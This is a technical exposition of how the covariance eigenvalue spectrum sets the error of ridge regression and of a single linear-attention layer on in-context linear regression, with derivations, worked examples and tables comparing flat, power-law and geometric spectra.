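# How the eigenvalue spectrum of the data covariance sets the error of in-context linear regression

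## The regression task, the predictors and the three spectra

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) gives the example of a model that translates a new word after seeing a few English words with their Klingon translations in the prompt. Tasks like this are hard to analyse because nobody can write down the distribution they come from. Theorists therefore study linear regression, where they can specify the distribution. The prompt is a list of M input vectors xᵢ with numerical labels yᵢ, followed by one more vector x, and the model has to predict its label y.

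Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, credit Garg and colleagues with starting this line of work in 2022. Garg's group trained transformers (the neural networks behind language models) on many random regression prompts and found that their predictions resembled those of ordinary least squares. In later experiments with noisy labels, the transformers came close to ridge regression, the best method for that problem. The best method's error depends heavily on the inputs, particularly on how their variance is spread across directions.

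### The data and the risk

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, give the problem a compact form. Each task has a hidden vector β with d coordinates, and each coordinate is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance ψ². The inputs x are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix H. The label is

y = βᵀx + ε,

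where ε is Gaussian noise of variance σ². The vector β stays the same throughout one prompt and changes from one prompt to the next. So the M pairs in a prompt are the only source of information about that prompt's β. The quantities H, ψ² and σ² are common to all prompts, and pretraining can build them into the weights.

The risk of a predictor is its expected squared error, averaged over the task, the examples, the final x and the noise. No predictor has a risk below σ², since the noise in the last label is independent of everything in the prompt. Subtracting σ² leaves the excess risk, which is the part a better predictor could reduce. (Wu and colleagues use "excess ICL risk" for something narrower, the gap between a partly trained attention model and the best model of its kind, so numbers from their paper need sorting before anyone compares them.)

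The crudest predictor ignores the prompt and always answers zero. Its error is y itself, so its risk is the variance of y. For a fixed x, the signal βᵀx has variance ψ²|x|², and the average of |x|² is the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. Always predicting zero therefore has excess risk

ψ² tr(H) = ψ² Σᵢ λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. Any useful predictor has to beat this number.

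### What the eigenvalues measure

Suppose x has two coordinates, each with variance 0.5, and that they tend to move together, with covariance 0.4:

H = [0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5].

A scatter plot of such inputs is a tilted ellipse. Its long axis runs along (1, 1), and x has variance 0.9 in that direction. Its short axis runs along (1, −1), with variance 0.1. These axes are the eigenvectors of H, and the variances are its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to 1, the trace of H, so the zero predictor's excess risk is ψ², with 0.9ψ² from the long axis and 0.1ψ² from the short one.

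A small eigenvalue has two opposing effects on the error. Because x varies little along the short axis, the examples carry little information about that component of β, but an error in that component also has little effect on the prediction. The excess risk of a good predictor is the net result of this trade-off summed over all directions, so it depends on the whole list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum.

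### Three spectra with the same total variance

Wu and colleagues work out their results for three kinds of spectrum. The flat spectrum (their "uniform" case) has s eigenvalues equal to 1/s and the rest zero. The power-law spectrum ("polynomial") has λᵢ = i⁻ᵃ for some a greater than 1. The geometric spectrum ("exponential") has λᵢ = 2⁻ⁱ, so each eigenvalue is half the one before.

For a fair comparison, the three spectra need the same total, since otherwise one carries more signal than another. The flat and geometric spectra already sum to 1 (the geometric one in the limit of many dimensions), but the power law i⁻ᵃ sums to about 1.645 at a = 2 and about 10.6 at a = 1.1. Wu and colleagues nominally assume a total of 1 but leave i⁻ᵃ unscaled. This is harmless in their theorems, which hold only up to constant factors, but it would distort a comparison of actual numbers. Dividing the power law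 by its sum fixes the total at 1, and at a = 2 the eigenvalues become 0.608·i⁻².

| Spectrum (total variance 1) | Largest eigenvalue | Tenth eigenvalue | Directions that hold 90% of the variance | Directions that hold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90 | 99 |
| Power-law, a = 2 | 0.608 | 0.0061 | 6 | 61 |
| Geometric | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 4 | 7 |

Of the three spectra, the power law at a = 2 has the largest share of its variance in a single direction, 61% against 50% for the geometric spectrum. But it also has a longer tail, and going from 90% to 99% of the variance takes fifty-five more directions, compared with three for the geometric spectrum. These many weak directions matter a good deal when prompts are long.

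### Ridge regression as the best possible predictor

Ridge regression estimates β by minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² + k|β|²,

the squared error on the examples plus a penalty k on the size of β. Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a column y, and the solution is β̂ = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Setting k = 0 gives ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when the prompt holds fewer examples than there are dimensions. Any positive k gives one.

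The penalty k = σ²/ψ² makes ridge regression Bayes-optimal here, meaning that no other predictor has a lower average error under the stated distribution of tasks. The argument is short. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of y given everything in the prompt, which means using the average of β given the examples. By Bayes' rule, the density of β given the examples is proportional to

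exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² / (2σ²) − |β|² / (2ψ²) ).

The exponent is quadratic in β, so this density is Gaussian and its mean is at its peak. Multiplying the exponent by −2σ² turns finding the peak into the ridge problem with k = σ²/ψ². Rasmussen and Williams give the same derivation in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, and trace the name "ridge regression" to the quadratic penalty from the prior.

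In the two-dimensional example, with M = 10 examples and σ² = ψ² = 1, the ridge penalty is k = 1. If we replace XᵀX by its average, 10H, the examples contribute 10 × 0.9 = 9 along the long axis, so ridge keeps 9/(9 + 1) = 9/10 of the least-squares estimate. Along the short axis they contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1, so ridge keeps half. The risk formula also depends on how each eigenvalue compares with σ²/(ψ²M).

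The only outside knowledge the ridge predictor uses is the ratio σ²/ψ². It gets whatever it needs about the covariance from XᵀX, computed afresh for each prompt, so H does not appear in its formula. Single-layer attention models are quite different in this respect.

Ridge's optimality depends partly on the assumption that β has no preferred direction, but that assumption can be relaxed. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) examines when ridge is the best continuous spectral filter for a fixed, non-random β. Spectral filters are methods that rescale the data's principal directions one by one. In high dimensions, the condition is that the spectrum of H is proportional to the same spectrum weighted by β's strength in each direction. This means β must be about equally strong, on average, at every eigenvalue, as it is when drawn from the isotropic prior.

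### One linear-attention layer as one gradient step

An attention layer updates each position of a prompt by adding a weighted sum of vectors computed from the prompt's positions. In a standard transformer, a softmax function converts raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights. Wu and colleagues show in an appendix how such a layer reduces to a very simple regression method.

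Arrange the prompt as a matrix Z with M + 1 columns. Column i holds xᵢ with yᵢ beneath it, and the last column holds x with a 0 as placeholder for the missing label. With trained matrices V, Q and K, the layer outputs

Z + VZ(QZ)ᵀ(KZ)/M,

and its bottom-right entry serves as the prediction. The placeholder adds nothing, which leaves

ŷ = (1/M) · (bottom row of V) · ZZᵀ · QᵀK · (x; 0).

The bottom row of ZZᵀ is (yᵀX, yᵀy). Now set the bottom row of V to zero except for its last entry v, and set the bottom-left block of QᵀK to zero, writing W for its upper-left block. Then QᵀK turns (x; 0) into (Wx; 0), and

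ŷ = (v/M) yᵀXWx = xᵀΓXᵀy/M, where Γ = vWᵀ.

Written out as a sum, this is (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵀΓxᵢ), an average of the labels in the prompt, each weighted by a learned similarity between its input and the new x. It is also the prediction after one step of gradient descent from b = 0 on half the average squared error over the prompt, (1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − bᵀxᵢ)². The gradient at b = 0 is −Xᵀy/M, so a step with the matrix Γ as step size gives b = ΓXᵀy/M, and applying this b to x gives the same ŷ. Γ is called a preconditioner because it rescales the step separately in each direction.

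Zeroing those blocks does not increase the error in this setting. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, write out the full prediction, which has four terms. One is the term above, and another has the same form with a rank-one matrix in place of Γ, so Γ can absorb it. The remaining two depend on the squared labels or on no labels. Flipping the signs of β and all the noise flips the sign of every label but leaves these two terms unchanged. Since both signs are equally likely, the two terms are uncorrelated with y and can only add error.

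That symmetry argument breaks if β has a non-zero mean, so that the tasks share a common component. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove that linear attention alone then has a strictly higher risk than linear attention followed by a linear version of the transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). They also trained small six-layer GPT-2 models on noiseless tasks in 20 dimensions. When the mean was zero, the loss was 0.003 with the MLP and 0.024 without it. When every coordinate of the mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with the MLP and 8.871 without it. The results for a single attention layer therefore assume centred tasks and are likely to fail on tasks with a large shared component.

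A plain gradient step has Γ = I, and as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out, its prediction in a long prompt tends to xᵀHβ, which is wrong unless H is the identity. In the two-dimensional example, it would shrink the estimate to nine tenths along the long axis and to one tenth along the short one, and no single step size can correct both. Letey's remedy is to set Γ = H⁻¹, which cancels the distortion so that a long prompt yields xᵀβ. For shorter prompts, the best Γ is a damped version of H⁻¹. In both cases the weights have to encode the covariance, whereas ridge regression estimates it from the prompt.

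Large language models mostly use softmax attention, but *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) gives two reasons to study linear attention. Its structure is simple enough for detailed analysis, and linear-attention mechanisms are becoming more common in real models. However, a linear-attention layer can pick up only the linear part of a non-linear relation between x and y. Softmax attention may be more similar to linear attention than it looks. According to *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026), the output of a softmax head with long contexts aligns, up to a positive factor, with a readout of its input tokens' covariance. For regression prompts, Xᵀy/M estimates the part of that covariance that links x to y. This result applies to long contexts, though, and the spectrum has most of its effect at moderate prompt lengths.

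### The prior matters as much as the covariance

The spectrum of H does not fix the difficulty of the problem on its own. It does so only together with the prior on β, and a change of coordinates shows why. Let H^½ be the matrix that stretches each principal direction by √λᵢ, and write x = H^½z, where z has the identity as its covariance. Passing from x to z is called whitening. The signal becomes

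βᵀx = βᵀH^½z = wᵀz, with w = H^½β,

and w has covariance ψ²H. So one and the same set of labels has two descriptions. In the first, the inputs are uneven and the task vector is isotropic. In the second, the inputs are isotropic and the task vector is uneven. Anyone who has H can convert a prompt from one form to the other and back, so every predictor for one form has a twin for the other with the same error. The Bayes risk is therefore identical, at every prompt length.

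Zhang, Wu and Bartlett have a more general result that covers both descriptions and allows any prior covariance matrix Ψ. As long as the signal is not much stronger than the noise, the lowest possible excess risk depends, up to constant factors, only on σ², M and the eigenvalues of Ψ^½HΨ^½. These eigenvalues are ψ²λᵢ in both descriptions above. When H and Ψ share their principal directions, each eigenvalue is the product of the input variance and the prior variance in one direction.

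Different priors can turn the same inputs into very different problems. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, consider inputs with covariance Σ and a task vector with covariance Σ⁻¹, which arises when someone observes isotropic inputs through a distorting matrix. The product of each input eigenvalue and the matching prior variance is then 1, so the problem is as hard as one with a flat spectrum, however steep the spectrum of Σ. Other theorems in the same paper use an isotropic prior, so a reader who looks only at the input covariance could wrongly apply a conclusion from one setting to the other. With λᵢ = i⁻² and a prior variance proportional to i⁻¹, the products fall as i⁻³, and the problem is easier than one would expect from the input spectrum alone. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted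 $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, call such a case "aligned", because the inputs and the signal are strong in the same directions.

The best predictor also depends on the prior. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives the posterior mean for a general Gaussian prior, in which the inverse of the prior covariance replaces the uniform penalty. In whitened coordinates the penalty is (σ²/ψ²)wᵀH⁻¹w, which penalizes the weak directions most. Ridge regression with an equal penalty on every coordinate of w would be a different and worse method. This agrees with Wu and Xu, who find that in many settings the best weighting is the inverse of the signal's covariance, whatever the spectrum of the inputs.

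Letey and colleagues use isotropic inputs and put all the structure into the task covariance, which is the whitened form of the problem of Wu and colleagues. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, keep two separate matrices, so they make two power-law assumptions, one for the input variances and one for the tail sums of the products. Because of the equivalence, formulas for the best attainable risk carry over between these papers after the change of coordinates. So do formulas for the best Γ, since xᵀΓXᵀy keeps its form with H^½ΓH^½ in place of Γ. Results on training carry over less easily, because stochastic gradient descent takes different paths in different coordinates, and a spectrum that slows learning in one form may not slow it in the other.

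### What a prediction of the error requires

For ridge regression with an isotropic prior, the excess risk depends only on the eigenvalues λᵢ, the noise variance σ², the prior variance ψ² and the number M of examples in the prompt. The dimension d does not matter separately, because directions with negligible variance contribute almost nothing. Rescaling the labels multiplies σ² and ψ² by the same factor, and rescaling the inputs multiplies every λᵢ and divides ψ² by the same factor. Neither changes the excess risk in units of σ², which therefore depends only on M and the ratios ψ²λᵢ/σ². The sum of these ratios is the signal-to-noise ratio, and the sharpest results of Wu and colleagues assume that it is at most a constant.

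A pretrained attention model also depends on N, the number of examples in each pretraining prompt, and T, the number of pretraining tasks. The learned Γ is tuned for N, and T limits how well the model can learn Γ. In their base experiment, Wu and colleagues set d = 100, N = M = 200 and σ = ψ = 1, and used the geometric spectrum and 100,000 training steps, each on a new task. Always predicting zero would have an excess risk of almost exactly 1 in this setup.

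## Ridge regression: reading the error off the spectrum

Tuned ridge regression is Bayes-optimal here, so its excess risk is the benchmark for every attention model. That risk is approximately a sum over the principal directions of H, where each direction's term depends on its eigenvalue and on one number shared by all directions.

### The error in one direction

Take coordinates along the principal directions and replace XᵀX by its average, MH, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The ridge problem then splits into separate problems, one for each direction. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, ridge keeps the fraction λ/(λ + μ_M) of the least-squares estimate, where

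μ_M = σ²/(ψ²M).

This number is the resolution threshold of a prompt with M examples. Ridge makes two kinds of error in each direction. Shrinkage removes the fraction μ_M/(λ + μ_M) of the true coefficient, which adds ψ²λμ_M²/(λ + μ_M)² to the prediction error (the bias). The label noise that survives the shrinkage adds ψ²μ_Mλ²/(λ + μ_M)² (the variance). The sum simplifies to

ψ² · μ_Mλ/(λ + μ_M).

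When λ is far above the threshold, this is about ψ²μ_M, which equals σ²/M whatever the eigenvalue. Here the two opposing effects of an eigenvalue cancel. When λ is far below the threshold, the cost is about ψ²λ, the direction's entire signal variance, and ridge does hardly better there than a predictor that ignores the direction. The exact expression always lies between half of the smaller value and the smaller value itself. Up to a constant factor, then,

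excess risk ≈ ψ² Σᵢ min(μ_M, λᵢ).

In the two-dimensional example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, ten examples and σ² = ψ² = 1, the threshold is 0.1. The long axis contributes 0.09 to the error and the short axis 0.05, for a total of 0.14. The min formula gives 0.2, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

### Random inputs and the conditions for the rule

For given inputs, the exact excess risk is the trace of H(XᵀX/σ² + I/ψ²)⁻¹, a special case of a formula that Sollich and Halees derive in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*. XᵀX varies from prompt to prompt around its average, MH. The average of an inverse is larger than the inverse of the average, so replacing XᵀX with MH underestimates the average risk. Sollich and Halees credit Opper and Vivarelli with proving this lower bound, which implies that the average excess risk is at least half the value given by the min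 formula.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) give the matching upper bound in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*. They split the directions at some index k into a strong group and a weak tail. Ridge learns almost nothing about the tail, so all the signal there goes into the error. A tail spread over many weak directions also acts like an extra ridge penalty of size Σ_{i>k} λᵢ on the strong group, so the total penalty on the strong directions is σ²/ψ² plus that sum.

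Wu and colleagues average these bounds over the Gaussian prior to get the min formula. The extra penalty could raise the threshold well above σ²/(ψ²M), but they assume a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, which rules this out. Because the tail sum cannot exceed tr(H), the assumption keeps the total penalty within a constant factor of σ²/ψ². When the noise is small, the assumption fails and the tail can set the threshold. Their printed proof reverses the inequality that defines the cut-off index and has λᵢ² in one sum where it should have λᵢ, but neither error affects the final formula.

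The result holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(M)) over the inputs in the prompt. Prompts that violate it become exponentially rare as M grows, but the proof does not specify the rate, so the guarantee may be meaningless for a prompt of five examples.

Tsigler and Bartlett's lower bounds require stronger assumptions than their upper bounds. According to *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026), the variance bound assumes independent coordinates, while the bias bound averages over random signs of the coefficients and requires a condition on the smallest eigenvalue of a data matrix. The first two requirements hold here because Gaussian inputs have independent coordinates along the principal directions and a centred Gaussian prior is symmetric under sign flips, but they may not hold for real data.

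None of these proofs keeps track of constants. Even in the best case, Tsigler and Bartlett's comparison allows their upper and lower expressions to differ by a factor of 4 for the bias and 9 for the variance. The min formula is therefore safe for finding how the error scales, but less safe for predicting its value.

### Effective dimension

Since ψ²μ_M equals σ²/M, the sum of the one-direction errors can also take the form

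excess risk ≈ (σ²/M) · Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ_M).

The sum on the right is the effective dimension. Each direction contributes the fraction of its estimate that ridge keeps, which is almost 1 for a strong direction and almost 0 for a weak one. Least squares with d coefficients and many examples has an excess risk of about σ²d/M, so ridge regression has roughly the error of least squares with as many coefficients as the effective dimension.

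For a decaying spectrum, the effective dimension is roughly the number of eigenvalues above the threshold. This shortcut fails badly for some flat spectra because it ignores the variance in the directions below the threshold. With s = 1,000, M = 100 and σ² = ψ² = 1, every eigenvalue is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.01, so the shortcut gives an effective dimension of zero. But each direction contributes 0.001/0.011, or one eleventh, so the effective dimension is actually 91 and the excess risk is 0.91.

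### A formula with the right constants

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, prove formulas for the bias and variance of ridge regression whose error is a small fraction of the risk itself, even when the risk is close to zero. They replace the random problem with one in which the directions separate, as in the calculation above, but with a larger penalty and a larger noise level. With the optimal penalty, and averaged over the Gaussian prior, their formulas reduce to a single equation for the excess risk ε:

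ε = ((σ² + ε)/M) · Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + (σ² + ε)/(ψ²M)).

This is the effective-dimension formula with σ² + ε in place of σ². The part of the signal that ridge has not learned behaves like extra noise in the labels, and ε is its variance. We can solve the equation by setting ε = 0 on the right, computing the left side, substituting the result back on the right and repeating. A few rounds are usually enough.

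The equation also explains the condition on the signal-to-noise ratio. Since ε cannot exceed ψ² tr(H), the additional noise is at most ψ² tr(H)/σ² times the original noise. When this ratio is 1, the solution lies between half and twice the min formula.

Sollich and Halees reached the same equation much earlier by tracking how uncertainty about the task shrinks with each new example, neglecting some correlations. Sollich first suspected that such approximations were strict bounds on the error, but he and Halees later found counterexamples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports this history and says the approximations typically enclose the true curve. The theorem of Cheng and Montanari requires Σβᵢ²/λᵢ to be finite, which is true in any finite number of dimensions but false for an isotropic β in infinitely many.

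Sollich and Halees also show that formulas based only on the eigenvalues have limited accuracy for Gaussian processes in general, because two problems can have the same spectrum but different errors. This can happen with non-Gaussian inputs such as text embeddings, but not with Gaussian inputs, whose spectrum determines the distribution of the prompt up to a rotation.

### The three rates

When σ² = ψ² = 1, the threshold is 1/M, and the min formula gives the rates that Wu and colleagues state for the three spectra.

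**Flat.** Every non-zero eigenvalue is 1/s, so all s directions cross the threshold together, at M = s. The excess risk is of order min(1, s/M). For prompts much shorter than s, ridge learns almost nothing, and for much longer ones the error falls as 1/M. The change is more gradual than the min formula suggests. For this spectrum the equation for ε has the closed solution

ε = (√(r² + 4) − r)/2, with r = M/s,

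which is 0.95 at M = s/10, 0.62 at M = s and 0.10 at M = 10s.

**Power law.** The eigenvalue i⁻ᵃ exceeds 1/M when i is below M^(1/a), so ridge learns about M^(1/a) directions at a cost of 1/M each. The tail beyond them sums to about M^(1/a−1)/(a − 1). Together they give

excess risk ≈ (a/(a − 1)) · M^(1/a−1).

Wu and colleagues drop the factor in front, which matters little at a = 2, where it equals 2, but at a = 1.1 it is 11. The tail directions, which ridge has not learned, contribute a fraction 1/a of the error, or half at a = 2 and 91% at a = 1.1. The exponent matters even more, since halving the error takes four times as many examples at a = 2 and about 2,000 times as many at a = 1.1.

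**Geometric.** The eigenvalue 2⁻ⁱ exceeds 1/M when i is below log₂M. Ridge therefore learns about log₂M directions, each of which adds about 1/M to the excess risk. The tail adds about 1/M more in total, so the excess risk is of order (log M)/M. Doubling the prompt length M raises just one more direction above the threshold, so the error falls by nearly half.

### Numbers for a prompt of 100 examples

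The table gives the values of both formulas for σ² = ψ² = 1 and M = 100. The power law appears twice, once as i⁻² and once rescaled to a total variance of 1.

| Spectrum | Total variance | Eigenvalues above 0.01 | Excess risk, min formula | Excess risk, equation for ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Flat, s = 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| i⁻² | 1.64 | 10 | 0.195 | 0.164 |
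| 0.608·i⁻² | 1 | 7 | 0.151 | 0.124 |
| 2⁻ⁱ | 1 | 6 | 0.076 | 0.065 |

If the eigenvalues are i⁻², for example, the first ten are at least 0.01 and contribute 0.01 each, or 0.10 together. The rest sum to 0.095, for a total of 0.195. If the eigenvalues are 2⁻ⁱ, the first six contribute 0.06 and the rest add 0.016, for a total of 0.076.

The min formula is 5% to 22% too high in every row, but the order of the spectra is the same in both columns. Rescaling the power law lowers its error by almost a quarter.

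### How many examples a target error requires

Solving the same formulas for M gives the prompt length needed for a given excess risk ε. For the flat spectrum, the min formula gives M = s/ε. For the raw power law, M = (a/((a − 1)ε))^(a/(a−1)), which is 4/ε² at a = 2. For the geometric spectrum, M ≈ (log₂M + 1)/ε. M appears on both sides, so solving for it takes a few rounds of substitution. The next table gives M for ε = 0.05.

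| Spectrum | M for excess risk 0.05, min formula | M for excess risk 0.05, equation for ε |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flat, s = 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| i⁻² | about 1,600 | about 1,000 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | about 950 | about 610 |
| 2⁻ⁱ | about 170 | about 140 |

The two formulas agree closely for the flat spectra but much less well for the power law, where the min formula overestimates the number of examples needed by more than 50%. For directions near the threshold, the min formula overstates the contribution to the error by up to a factor of two. A power law always has many such directions, while a flat spectrum has none at M = 10s or more. The power law's error also falls slowly as examples are added, so at a = 2, overestimating the error by 25% makes the estimated prompt length more than 50% too long.

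The target error affects the number of examples needed as much as the spectrum does. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes 5 times as many examples for a flat spectrum, between 6 and 7 times as many for the geometric spectrum, and 25 times as many for a power law with a = 2.

### When a flat spectrum is easier than a power law

The two flat spectra in the first table have the largest errors, but a flat spectrum is not always harder than a decaying one. Its difficulty depends on s. When s = 1, the whole signal lies in one direction, and no spectrum with the same total variance is easier.

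Moving variance from a weaker direction to a stronger one always lowers the total error, because each direction's error, μ_Mλ/(λ + μ_M), rises more and more slowly as λ grows. Among all spectra with at most d directions and the same total variance, the flat spectrum over all d directions therefore has the highest error. When one spectrum is more concentrated than another throughout, it has the lower error. A power law is more concentrated than a flat spectrum at the top but has an infinite tail, so neither is more concentrated throughout, and which one has the lower error depends on M.

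For M above s, the min formula gives s/M for the flat spectrum and about 1.56/√M for the power law 0.608·i⁻². The two are equal when M is about 0.4s². For shorter prompts the power law has the lower error, and for longer ones the flat spectrum does:

- With s = 10, the flat spectrum becomes easier at about 45 examples.
- With s = 50, it becomes easier at about 1,050 examples. This is why the two need almost the same number of examples in the min column of the table above (1,000 and 950). At a target of 0.01 the flat spectrum is far ahead, with 5,000 examples against about 24,000.
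- With s = 1,000, it becomes easier only at about 410,000 examples.

A flat spectrum has a finite number of directions to learn, so once a prompt is long enough to resolve them all, the error falls as 1/M. Under a power law, there are always more directions just below the threshold for being resolved, so the error falls more slowly.

The geometric spectrum also eventually gives a higher error than a flat one, but only when s is below about log₂M + 1. For s = 50 that would take around 2⁴⁹ examples, so in practice the geometric spectrum gives a lower error than any flat spectrum with more than a couple of dozen directions.

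### The capacity condition of kernel regression

Statisticians had a version of the power-law rate long before anyone studied prompts. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on features of the input, possibly infinitely many of them, and the covariance of the features plays the part of H. Caponnetto and De Vito, in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, classify problems by how fast the eigenvalues tₙ of that covariance fall. Their condition, which later authors call the capacity condition, is

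α ≤ nᵇtₙ ≤ β for all n,

with b greater than 1 and fixed positive constants α and β. The power law i⁻ᵃ satisfies it with b = a. Caponnetto and De Vito treat the finite-dimensional case, which includes the flat spectrum, as b = ∞, with a rate of 1/M. The geometric spectrum falls between these cases, because it decays faster than any power but never reaches zero.

The effective dimension is central to their analysis as well. Under the capacity condition it grows as λ^(−1/b) when the penalty λ shrinks, and at λ = μ_M this gives the M^(1/a) learned directions of the power law. Sutherland (2017), in *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)*, found that their bound on this quantity had the wrong constant, and replaced it with

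β^(1/b) · (π/b)/sin(π/b) · λ^(−1/b).

For eigenvalues 0.1·n⁻² and λ = 0.001, the effective dimension is 15.2. The original upper bound gives 6.3, which is too small, and the corrected one gives 15.7. The main theorem of Caponnetto and De Vito still holds because it uses only the power of λ. The corrected constant is also useful for in-context regression. At a = 2 it is π/2, or 1.57, compared with 2 in the min formula, and the factor β^(1/b) shows how the bound depends on the scale of the eigenvalues.

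The final error rates carry over less directly. Caponnetto and De Vito prove a rate of M^(−bc/(bc+1)), where c lies between 1 and 2 and measures how regular the target is. At a = 2 this gives M^(−2/3) for c = 1, up to a logarithm, and M^(−4/5) for c = 2. The rule for in-context regression gives M^(−1/2), which is slower than either, so using the exponent from the kernel literature would greatly underestimate the error at long prompt lengths.

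The difference comes from the assumptions about the target. In terms of the task vector β, Caponnetto and De Vito require Σ βᵢ²λᵢ^(1−c) to stay below a fixed bound. For c = 1 this bounds the length of β. Each coordinate of a vector drawn from the isotropic prior has expected square ψ², so the vector's squared length is about ψ²d, which grows with d. For the power law, the sum for such a vector stays bounded as d grows only if c is below 1 − 1/a. Putting this limiting value into the formula gives an exponent of −(a − 1)/a, the same as in the M^(1/a−1) of Wu and colleagues.

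This value of c is outside the range that Caponnetto and De Vito cover. *Optimal Rates for Regularization Operators in Learning Theory* extends the theory to rougher targets, using a parameter r for the target and s for the effective dimension, and requires r + s > 1/2. With r = c/2 and s = 1/a (not the number of flat directions), the isotropic prior gives r + s = 1/2 + 1/(2a), which satisfies the condition. Because r < 1/2 here, the optimality proof also relies on extra unlabeled inputs. The bound of Wu and colleagues needs none, but it covers only the average over a Gaussian prior, whereas the kernel results hold for the worst case in a class of problems.

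The capacity condition remains standard. *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal* (2025) assumes the same polynomial decay and obtains the same rates for noise with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, which suggests that the Gaussian noise in the in-context setting is mostly a convenience. The assumption of an exact power law is harder to defend. *Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality* (2016) finds no strong reason to expect one in complex data, and considers other shapes, such as decay with extra logarithmic factors. The min formula takes any list of eigenvalues, so it doesn't need this assumption.

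A power law in the inputs can also carry over to non-linear features. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose variances are proportional to j^(−α) and sum to 1. For α above 1, the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels on these inputs decay with the same exponent as the input variances. For α below 1, the sum of the unscaled variances j^(−α) grows without limit as dimensions are added, so the rate M^(1/a−1) no longer applies and the error depends on d. The paper finds that, for a particular family of kernels, the effective dimension still governs the risk in that range and falls as α rises.

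## One attention layer when test and pretraining prompts have the same length

A single linear-attention layer predicts xᵀΓXᵀy/M, where Γ is fixed in pretraining and is the same for every prompt. The best Γ and the resulting error both have closed forms.

### The best preconditioner

Take coordinates along the principal directions of H. All the layer has to go on is the vector Xᵀy/N. Its i-th entry, rᵢ, is the average over the examples of the label times the example's i-th coordinate. In an endless prompt rᵢ would equal λᵢβᵢ. With N examples it scatters around that value. The label noise adds a variance of σ²λᵢ/N. The signal from all the other directions is also in the labels, and it adds ψ²(tr(H) − λᵢ)λᵢ/N. The average square of the i-th coordinate also misses λᵢ a little, which for Gaussian inputs adds 2ψ²λᵢ²/N. Together these make

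ψ²λᵢ(c + λᵢ)/N, with c = tr(H) + σ²/ψ².

The layer estimates βᵢ as gᵢrᵢ, where gᵢ is the entry of Γ for that direction. The error of this estimate adds

ψ²λᵢ(1 − gᵢλᵢ)² + ψ²gᵢ²λᵢ²(c + λᵢ)/N

to the excess risk. The first term is large when gᵢ is too small, and the second when gᵢ is too large. Setting the derivative with respect to gᵢ to zero gives the best compromise:

gᵢ = 1/(c/N + (N+1)λᵢ/N).

Wu and colleagues prove the same result in matrix form, Γ = ((c/N)I + ((N+1)/N)H)⁻¹. They also show that this minimiser is unique, so a Γ that mixes the principal directions cannot achieve a lower error.

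In the two-dimensional example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, N = 10 and σ² = ψ² = 1, c is 2 and the entries gᵢ of Γ are 0.84 and 3.23. On average the layer recovers the fraction gᵢλᵢ of each coefficient, which is 76% along the long axis and 32% along the short one, compared with 90% and 50% for ridge.

### Average covariance against the prompt's own

Ridge and the attention layer look almost alike when written side by side for a prompt of N examples:

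- ridge: (XᵀX/N + (σ²/ψ²)/N · I)⁻¹ Xᵀy/N
- attention layer: (((N+1)/N)H + c/N · I)⁻¹ Xᵀy/N

The layer replaces the prompt's covariance XᵀX/N with the average covariance H from pretraining, which raises the penalty from σ²/ψ² to σ²/ψ² + tr(H). In any finite prompt some directions happen to be correlated, so signal from one leaks into the estimate for another. Ridge regression uses XᵀX, which contains these correlations, to separate the directions. The layer cannot do this with a fixed Γ, so the leaked signal acts as additional noise.

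Ridge also has some leakage, so its error equation has σ² + ε in place of σ². The corresponding term for the attention layer is σ² + ψ²tr(H) + ψ²λᵢ, which includes the whole signal. As prompts get longer, ε shrinks to zero but ψ²tr(H) stays constant.

### The exact error on M examples

Suppose pretraining has fixed gᵢ with prompts of N examples and the test prompt has M. Only the scatter of rᵢ changes, so the excess risk is

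ψ² Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − gᵢλᵢ)² + (ψ²/M) Σᵢ gᵢ²λᵢ²(c + λᵢ).

The first sum is a bias that N alone determines. The second is a variance that falls as 1/M.

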